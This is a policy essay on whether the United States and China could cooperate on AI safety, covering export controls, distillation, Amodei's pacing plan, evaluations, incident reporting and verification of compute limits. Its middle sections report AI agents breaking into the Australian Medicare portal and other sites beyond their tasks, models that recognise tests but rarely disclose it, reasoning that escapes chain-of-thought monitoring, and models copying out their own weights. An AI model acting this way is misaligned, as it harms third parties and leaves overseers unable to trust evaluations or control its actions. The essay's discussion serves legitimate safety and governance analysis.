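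Chinese companies have become more open since the summer, when few of them published safety results. Thorbecke reports that Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to test whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model. Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.AI released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews. These steps are voluntary and only a few weeks or months old, and Thorbecke doubts that they will be enough.

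China can ask the same question about the United States. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

### Spies and copied models

Another fear is that Chinese participants would use the talks to learn secrets. In 1999, a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had gathered American nuclear secrets by combining espionage with close reading of published research and frequent contact with scientists at the weapons laboratories. Scholars at Stanford disputed much of the committee's evidence, but the exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories still collapsed.

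In AI, the copying that American companies complain about happens without any talks. In distillation, a developer asks another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but American companies forbid competitors to distil theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September US government agencies accused Chinese firms of similar copying from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. China's commerce ministry called the charge baseless, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), and ABC News reported that Beijing accused Washington of trying to build an American monopoly.

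Shultz considers distillation a commercial problem rather than a threat to national security. It is at least partly both, since an army could use a copied skill at finding software flaws. But if Chinese companies can learn this much through ordinary customer accounts, a safety body would teach them little more. That would change if its members brought their unreleased models or worked in each other's laboratories. Some American supporters of the talks hope to gather information too.

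### Chips and the gap in computing power

China might also demand access to American chips as the price of cooperation. Its delegation protested against American restrictions at the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, so it would be surprising if the subject never came up again. These are the main changes to the restrictions since they began:

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them |
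| October 2023 | Extended the limits to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers |
| April to August 2025 | Blocked Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, then let sales resume |
| December 2025 | Announced that China could buy the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricted the use of American chips by Chinese companies in other countries |

The controls still ban the best American AI chips from China but allow some others. The US has approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to US records reported by EconoTimes.

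The latest rule deals with a loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres when they could not buy them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centres abroad must now identify their users if they serve companies from China and certain other countries. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government thinks the risk of smuggling is higher. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

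Without special approval, a foreign data centre may offer companies from China and the other listed countries no more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800, so the cap equals about 760 H100s. Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more. Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". Washington issued the rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

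The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The gap in what the models can do is smaller. In a letter of 12 November, American senators cited estimates that the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind. China's developers have evidently made up for some of their shortage of computing power, whether by better engineering, renting chips or copying.

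Supporters of a deal disagree about whether to trade chips for safety. Thorbecke (2026) argues against it in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, because the response to a danger that crosses borders should not depend on the state of a trade dispute. Peter Salib (2026) disagrees in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington can get a mutual slowdown only if it is ready to threaten to "throttle" trade.

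### Should democracies secure a lead first?

Anthropic has made the most prominent case for negotiating from strength. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security for the company, told the US Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up (Chhabra (2025)). In a later post about what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies would be most likely to engage China successfully on safety if America had first defended its lead in computing power. The argument has some theoretical support. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is far ahead can be careful, while one with a rival close behind cuts safety.

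Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, turned this into a plan on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face attacked targets nobody had given them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In January he had written that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. Now he proposes three steps, which do not have to follow strictly in order:

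1. Frontier AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed itself to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

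Amodei does not want America to lose its lead by taking the first two steps. In his essay, as quoted by Shultz, he writes that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects might then lose control of their AI, or keep control and be able to dominate democracies militarily. Amodei therefore wants Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling, remote access and distillation. He expects these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. He also writes in the essay that slowing AI globally will require cooperation with China.

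Amodei makes these two seemingly contradictory demands because he thinks even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but if China is six to nine months behind, America can't slow down for that long without losing its lead. The lead would have to grow, or China would have to slow down too.

Widening the lead takes time, however. Suppose China is eight months behind and tighter controls cut its pace to two-thirds of America's. After a year the lead would be 12 months, and after three years it would be 20. Amodei's botnet could arrive within the first year. The calculation also assumes that American companies keep going at full speed while the lead grows, which is what he wants them to stop doing. On these numbers, cooperation with China would have to start before the lead is secure.

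The fear that China would pull ahead is also weaker if Chinese companies owe much of their progress to copying. If American companies slowed down at the frontier, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down as well. They would be more likely to pull ahead if they had made most of that progress themselves, but then a crackdown on distillation would do little to hold them back.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead consists of. It could mean better models, more factories or more electricity, and a small advantage in one of these doesn't amount to military domination. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume America would still control an AI that powerful. Nobody has tested whether a rival that falls further behind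 becomes more willing to negotiate. It might instead race harder, steal more or wait to negotiate until it has caught up.

### What are Beijing's objections?

Chinese commentators had suspected the motives behind safety talks before Amodei's essay appeared. Thorbecke reported on 10 September that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, had warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July, Xi had said that he opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

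The essay seemed to confirm the suspicion. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". An editorial in the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. Hinton gives a similar reason for including China.

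The best evidence for this objection is Amodei's statement, quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), that his measures would slow China's progress and widen America's lead. But Amodei does not speak for the American government, and Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown. Stan remarks that the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy. The incident alerts that Washington proposed that month would not limit what China could build, but a joint slowdown would, so Chinese officials have much better reason to fear containment from a slowdown.

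A related Chinese complaint is that a country which withholds chips cannot ask for trust. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains in *The News International* that Beijing finds it ironic for a government to ask for cooperation while restricting the computing power that cooperation would need. The Cold War suggests that export controls and cooperation can coexist. The United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union for four decades, and during that time Washington shared its basic warhead locks, set up the hotline and agreed to limit missiles. But the Soviet Union was roughly America's equal in nuclear weapons when it accepted those limits in 1972, whereas China would be accepting limits on AI while behind the United States.

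Amodei's choice of words probably made agreement harder. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against common threats. The study did not cover the leaders who would decide.

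Finally, Chinese critics point out that American companies keep racing to build AI while warning about it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, and that this raises its valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks Anthropic wants protection from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Some Americans have similar doubts. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

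A warning can be true even if someone profits from it. China's regulator described the same kinds of incident in the framework it released two days after the essay. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had also asked the US government to prepare to pace AI-run research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Chinese engineers are under competitive pressure too. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his best skill within a year. Liu keeps working because other companies' models would develop without him. He also wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so.

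### Could a Western body start and let China join later?

Amodei wants democracies to begin without waiting for China, because the danger may be only months away. Official talks between the United States and China stopped for 28 months after the Geneva meeting. The network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China, began three joint tests in less than a year. A Western body could build on this work, and its members could show each other more of their methods because they already share intelligence and defence secrets.

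A body that excluded China for the sake of speed could still spend years on disputes over how far to regulate AI, since Washington and Brussels already disagree about that.

The greater weakness of a Western body is that it could not control what Chinese companies release. The Toda Peace Institute, replying to an earlier proposal by Amodei for a coalition of democracies, points out that a catastrophic loss of control would harm members and non-members alike. Open-weight models already make this a practical problem. A Western body could test a new Chinese model once its weights were public, and its members could forbid their companies to offer it, but they could not delay its release or recall the copies. If China is six to nine months behind, a capability that Western companies hold back could be free to download from a Chinese company within a year. Some Chinese developers are becoming more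 cautious, and Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed, but a Western body would have had no part in that decision.

China has joined several regimes that others started, though it often took a long time.

| Regime | Began | China joined | What membership offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 1992 | Standing as a recognised nuclear power |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1987 | 1991 | Money to replace the banned gases |
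| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Applied in 2004, not admitted | A say in export rules for missiles |
| Financial Action Task Force (money laundering) | 1989 | 2007 | A say in rules that affect banks everywhere |
| World Trade Organization | 1995 | 2001 | Secure access to export markets |

Of these three agreements, China joined the Montreal Protocol fastest. The protocol's members had agreed to restrict trade in the banned gases with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 they set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. China took 22 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during that time, according to American intelligence, it helped Pakistan design a nuclear weapon. Joining the World Trade Organization took China 15 years of negotiation, counting from its 1986 application to the organization's predecessor.

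A Western AI body would need to offer something China wants, most obviously chips, but in November 2026 American policy was moving away from offering them. Unlike in 1991, when it joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone, China now has a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and can ask other countries to join that instead. The longer Western governments write rules without China, the more Beijing will see those rules as keeping it permanently in second place.

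The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance, while countries with national AI institutes work together on the same subjects. Western governments could then move at their own speed on testing and containment. If they also sent their drafts to Chinese evaluators from the start, China could later join a body whose methods its own scientists had helped write.

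## What would a shared safety agenda have to cover?

Two existing lists of research priorities show what Chinese and Western members of a common body could work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), had participants from 11 countries. The 2026 contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and the Chinese state think tank CAICT, but the contributor list does not include the American government's institute.

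The other list is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which came out on 26 July, the day of Hinton's speech in Shanghai. Most of its thirteen points are about growth, data, energy and help for developing countries. Point 10 is about safety, and a few others touch on it.

The table compares the two lists on eight items that a shared agenda would need.

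| Item | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines and thresholds | Both | "Tiered management" of risks, no red lines |
| Evaluations | Yes, in detail | Yes, including mutual recognition |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Information sharing and emergency response |
| Nuclear launch decisions | No | No |
| Misuse in cyber and biology | Yes, in detail | Misuse in general |
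| Release of open-weight models | Yes, in detail | Safety guidelines for open-source communities |
| Theft of model weights | Not among the priorities by policy area | No |
| Research on alignment and monitoring | Yes, in detail | Research on safety and interpretability |

Both lists include evaluations, incidents, misuse, open-weight models and safety research in some form. The Chinese entries are only a few words each. They show that Beijing is willing to discuss these subjects, but not which measures it would accept. A newer Chinese plan, from July 2026, covers eight areas of cooperation, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

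### Red lines need numbers

The IDAIS scientists proposed in 2024 that no AI should copy itself without human approval. Governments could accept this rule and still disagree about whether a particular model had broken it. They would first have to agree on a test and a threshold, meaning a result that obliges the developer to act. For example, testers could place an agent in a closed network with a spare server and count how often it gets a working copy of itself running on that server. Members would have to decide whether to tell the agent to copy itself, which measures what it can do, or to give it another task and see whether it copies itself anyway, which measures what it tends to do.

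They would also have to agree on the number of attempts. Suppose the limit is a success rate of 1 per cent. A model that succeeds 14 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row, so 20 straight failures are weak evidence that its success rate is below the limit. Testers need about 300 attempts before a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has only a 5 per cent chance of failing them all.

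Another of the scientists' red lines, that no AI should improve itself without human approval, is harder to measure. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and no single test shows when people have stopped directing it. The Singapore Consensus prioritizes measuring how far developers have automated their research and finding ways for authorities to learn when a company's internal use of AI crosses a threshold. A rival could also use such figures to judge how fast the company is moving.

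The contributors think even competitors may gain from sharing carefully defined thresholds. But they say researchers still have to work out clear red lines for loss of control. Chinese and Western experts could start drafting thresholds now. A promise to stop at them is much further off, because it could force a company to give up its best product.

### What evaluations can and cannot show

Members could test the same model together, or each could test models at home and accept the others' results. Similarly, the EU and the United States each normally rely on the other's inspections of drug factories. The Action Plan proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", though it lists them among ways to help developing countries.

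An institute can only accept a result from the other side if it knows how that result was produced. The Singapore Consensus recommends that every evaluation report describe the version of the system, the environment, the task, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, and what counted as success. Chinese and Western institutes could agree on a standard form for these reports and try it on an open-weight model within months.

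Access to closed models is a problem even between allies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports from September 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) would not get to test the two companies' new models. AISI later tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, so access had not ended for good. But it seems to depend on the companies' goodwill, and a Chinese institute could expect much less of that.

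Testers also need secure facilities. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after some agents took action against real people, which their task did not involve. By October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened the agents' internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. An international body that tested dangerous models would need at least the same protections.

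Even a well-run evaluation may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. AISI published new evidence of this problem on 2 December 2026. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Suppose a model passes all 300 runs of the copying test, but in 96 per cent of them it held back only because it suspected a test. Only the other 12 runs would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and by the same standard as before, 12 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of 22 per cent. This is a worst case, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing what it does, and the 96 per cent figure does not measure how often suspicion changed the result.

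Evaluators cannot rely on models to disclose when they recognise a test. In an earlier AISI test, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed this in 11 per cent of interactions.

The other finding concerns the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Evaluators read it for signs that the model is planning something it should not do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, 凤凰网科技 reports. Earlier models had managed this only with problems of about six minutes. A model that can solve maths problems this way also needs less visible text to plan something it should not do, although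 the two tasks are different. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Better access could restore some confidence. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings and change them during a test. They could then try to suppress a model's awareness of the test and see whether it behaves differently. But no American company is likely to give a Chinese institute such access, or the other way round. More realistically, each country's own institute could run these tests, using methods that all the members helped develop. Members would also need to know what models do outside tests, which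 is one purpose of incident reports.

### A reporting duty and the Medicare case

An OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and the case shows what a reporting duty could change. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, so it broke into the Medicare portal and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

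This was on 18 June in the United States. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation first, and has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

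A reporting duty could have three stages. The European Union's cybersecurity rules already require providers of important services to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The table applies a somewhat looser timetable to the Medicare case, counting from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the breach.

| Stage | What the company would have to report | What OpenAI would have told Australia |
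|---|---|---|
| Day one, by 13 August | Which system, when, whether anyone ordered it, whether the agent is still active | An agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June without instructions to do so |
| Week one, by 19 August | The flaw, the logs, what the agent took or changed, and other systems it reached | The agent ran commands through the public reporting page without a password, read internal files and left a small test file |
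| After the investigation, by mid-September | The cause, why nobody noticed, and what the company has changed | The agent lacked the usual safeguards, and OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old runs |

The Australian government would have heard about four weeks sooner. It still would not have heard in June, because OpenAI did not yet know. OpenAI took nearly eight of the twelve weeks between the breach and the email to record the incident, so a useful duty would also require companies to monitor their agents while they run and log their actions. Each member government would also need a contact point staffed at all hours, because a warning within 24 hours is of little use if it goes to an inbox that someone reads once a day.

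Companies have a reason to stay silent about incidents if no rule requires them to report. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune.

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could fine companies. Frontier developers would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developers' intentions (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)). That definition could include a model that misbehaves without doing any damage. A review of the Medicare case had recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*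 (2026)). The government accepted this recommendation, but no duty exists yet and there is no start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and offers to help work out how companies and governments should disclose such cases.

A common body could apply the same three stages between countries, which would go further than the channel the United States and China agreed on in September. Its members would first have to settle the details that channel leaves open, such as what counts as an incident. They could also limit who sees each report. The day-one warning contains nothing that helps a competitor, but the week-one report describes a flaw that others could exploit, so it should go only to the victim and whoever can repair the software. Every member could get a version of the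 final report that leaves out the exploitable details.

### Nuclear weapons, pandemics and cyberattacks

In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi promised in writing to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The next step would be a text that all the nuclear powers sign, including Russia. They would have to decide whether it also covers AI in warning systems, because an officer might simply accept the AI's assessment. Each country has good reason to keep this promise even if the others break it, since a mistaken launch would bring retaliation on its own cities. The UN scientific panel and WAICO may deal only with civilian AI, so the nuclear powers would probably have to negotiate the text elsewhere.

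Hinton expected little cooperation on misuse because governments attack each other's computers. But governments also have an interest in stopping criminals and terrorists, most clearly in biology, because a pandemic would spread beyond the country someone meant to attack. The Singapore Consensus reports that AI models already outperform experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of biological and chemical capabilities, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards on some of these models. It calls for studies of how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

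Screening may be the easiest of these to start with. Many companies that make DNA to order already check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but if companies in one country do not, an attacker can order from there. Members would need to agree on which sequences are dangerous and which customers have a legitimate use for them, but nobody would have to reveal anything about a frontier model. Sharing data filters is more delicate, because someone could use a precise list of what to remove to learn what is dangerous.

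Cooperation against cyberattacks needs more trust. The contributors want harder tests of what models can do, faster repair of software flaws and shared reports of serious attacks that used AI. They write that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. But a flaw is valuable to spies until someone repairs it. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, and the US government has a formal procedure for deciding which flaws to keep for its own use. Each side will therefore hesitate to tell the other what its models have found. The two sides could begin with free software that both countries depend on, report each flaw to the people who maintain the software, and publish it once a repair is available.

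### Open and stolen weights

Members could agree to require developers to test, before publishing a model's weights, what the model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. The Singapore Consensus also lists filtering training data, currently the safeguard hardest to remove after release, and making a model forget dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that nobody can easily teach it again. Researchers have not yet made this kind of forgetting reliable.

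Closed models give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a closed American model crosses a threshold for cyberattacks, software makers may have only about four months to repair the flaws it can find before anyone can download a model that finds them too. Western institutes could use that time to warn Chinese developers about what to test for.

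The hardest question is when a developer must keep its weights closed. This limit would mostly affect Chinese companies. A rule that restricted the release of both closed and open models, but open ones more strictly, would be easier to defend in Beijing. The Action Plan leaves some room for compromise, since it promotes the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology. Guidelines on testing before release seem possible soon, but neither government has proposed a joint limit on release.

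Limits on release do not help much if someone steals the weights. A common standard could limit how many employees may copy them and how much data may leave a company's servers, and set rules for storing them, without making any company reveal its defences. But Chinese spies are among the thieves American companies fear most, and Chinese companies have similar reasons to fear American spies. Neither government is likely to promise to stop spying, or to believe such a promise from the other.

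The members' interests overlap more when the risk is that the model itself will copy its weights elsewhere. A model that escapes human control might first send its weights to an outside server, and some of the defences against spies would also slow that transfer. If the weights take up a terabyte and a company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold them, the transfer would take 100 days, which gives staff time to notice. A standard for this kind of protection would benefit every member, even if members spy on each other.

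### Research on alignment and monitoring

Hinton wanted countries to share this research above all. Members could publish warning signs and failed attempts, which are among the safest results to share, along with methods for checking whether a model's written reasoning is honest. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety evaluations, and the Singapore Consensus raises the newer problem that people may no longer understand this supervision. It calls for ways to verify that the supervising systems are trustworthy, and suggests using AI systems that cannot act on their own to monitor agents.

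Scientists can start on open-weight models once they agree which ones to use, though nobody yet has a reliable alignment method to share.

Developers in both countries could help with monitoring by promising to keep their best models' reasoning readable, as long as the others do too. If models become cheaper or faster when they reason without text, each company will be tempted to train them that way, and a company that refuses may lose customers. A joint promise would need more trust than publishing papers, since a company could break it in training without outsiders seeing it.

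### Which items need the least trust?

The table ranks the eight items by how much a country would lose if it complied and another did not, from smallest loss to largest. The ranking is a judgement, and several items have an easy part that could start well before the rest.

| Rank | Item | What could begin at once | What needs more trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear launch decisions | A written promise by all nuclear powers | Limits on AI in warning systems |
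| 2 | Research on alignment and monitoring | Publishing warning signs, failed attempts and methods tested on open-weight models | Sharing training methods; a promise to keep reasoning readable |
| 3 | Incident reporting | Contact points, a standard form and day-one warnings | Details of flaws and of near misses |
| 4 | Misuse in cyber and biology | Screening of DNA orders; repairs to shared free software | Exchanging newly found flaws |
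| 5 | Theft of model weights | A standard for stopping models from copying themselves out | Proof that companies meet it |
| 6 | Evaluations | Common methods, tried on open-weight models | Access to each other's closed models |
| 7 | Release of open-weight models | Guidelines for testing before release | A limit above which developers keep weights closed |
| 8 | Red lines and thresholds | Drafting and trying out the tests | A duty to stop when a model reaches the threshold |

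Incident reporting comes third because a country that warns others gives away little at first, even if it gets no warnings in return. It would rank lower if members had to report every near miss, since a full list would show how advanced their unreleased models are. Institutes could start on evaluation methods immediately, but evaluations come sixth because the closed models that matter most are the ones companies guard most closely.

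The easy parts of most items would help members notice a danger, but the last two items could require a company to give up a product. Members would therefore want evidence that others were following those rules before accepting them.

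## How could members check that the others keep their word?

Some promises need little checking. If a Chinese institute shares a method for catching deceptive models, a British one can test it. The Chinese institute may hold back better results, but a country that loses little by sharing has reason to share. Members can find out whether a hotline works by calling it. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models is easy to check because anyone can see when a company has released them.

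Members need verification for promises that a country could break in secret, such as a promise not to train models above a certain size, to test a model before using it widely, or to keep its safeguards running. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses which agreements states could verify now and which only after five years of serious effort.

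| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Limits on training and large-scale deployment restrict what data centres compute, so most verification research deals with chips. A country can copy code and data onto a drive, but it has to get chips from a few manufacturers, put them in a building and supply them with power.

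### How big is a forbidden training run?

Suppose members agree that nobody may train a model with 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) or more operations without permission. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform almost 10^15 operations a second, but it is often idle while data reaches it, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is more realistic. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 chips to finish in that time.

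Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts (MW), as much as about 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 32,000 chips draw 39 MW, and at $30,000 each they cost nearly $1 billion. Such a project is hard to hide because it needs a large power supply, heavy cooling equipment and many suppliers. A run of 10^24 operations needs only 320 chips, which draw about 0.4 MW, cost less than $10 million and would fit into a few shipping containers.

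Newer chips change the calculation. Nvidia gives specifications for a 100 MW data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which works out at 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Each chip has a peak of 4 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.75 × 10^16 in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies may have done larger runs since, because the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. The table assumes that chips run at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days.

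| Operations in the run | H100 | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 chips, 0.4 MW | 80 chips, 0.2 MW | 18 chips, 0.05 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 chips, 39 MW | 8,000 chips, 20 MW | 1,800 chips, 5 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 chips, 190 MW | 40,000 chips, 100 MW | 9,200 chips, 23 MW |

A training run the size of Grok 4's still needs a large site, but a run of 10^26 operations may not if the developer can train in 8-bit arithmetic.

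Researchers disagree about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them cap the number of operations anyone may use in training, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27. The lowest cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would also require monitoring of any group of chips as powerful as 16 H100s. Checks that could enforce a limit of 10^27 would be far too coarse to monitor groups that small.

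### Finding the chips

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that, to enforce a limit, it helps to know where the chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. The available methods provide different parts of this information and expose different secrets.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Little from images; power records also cover factories and military bases | Yes |
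| Chip sales records | Chips that have gone missing | How much compute each company owns | Partly |
| Inspections | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | The site's layout and equipment | Yes, if the host lets inspectors in |
| Hardware in or beside the chips | A chip's location or forbidden uses of it | Possibly models and data, if the hardware has a backdoor | Some features do, but a state could probably defeat them |
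| Proofs about a training run | False claims about how a developer trained a model | Very little, if the checking computers are secure | Only in research and small trials |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Anything else the staff know | Yes, in other fields |

Members could use satellites to look for data centres without the host country's permission. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, because chips turn their electricity into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and fits into 2,000 square metres, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but it needs cooling towers that buildings of that size rarely have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample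 and missed all the smaller ones. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

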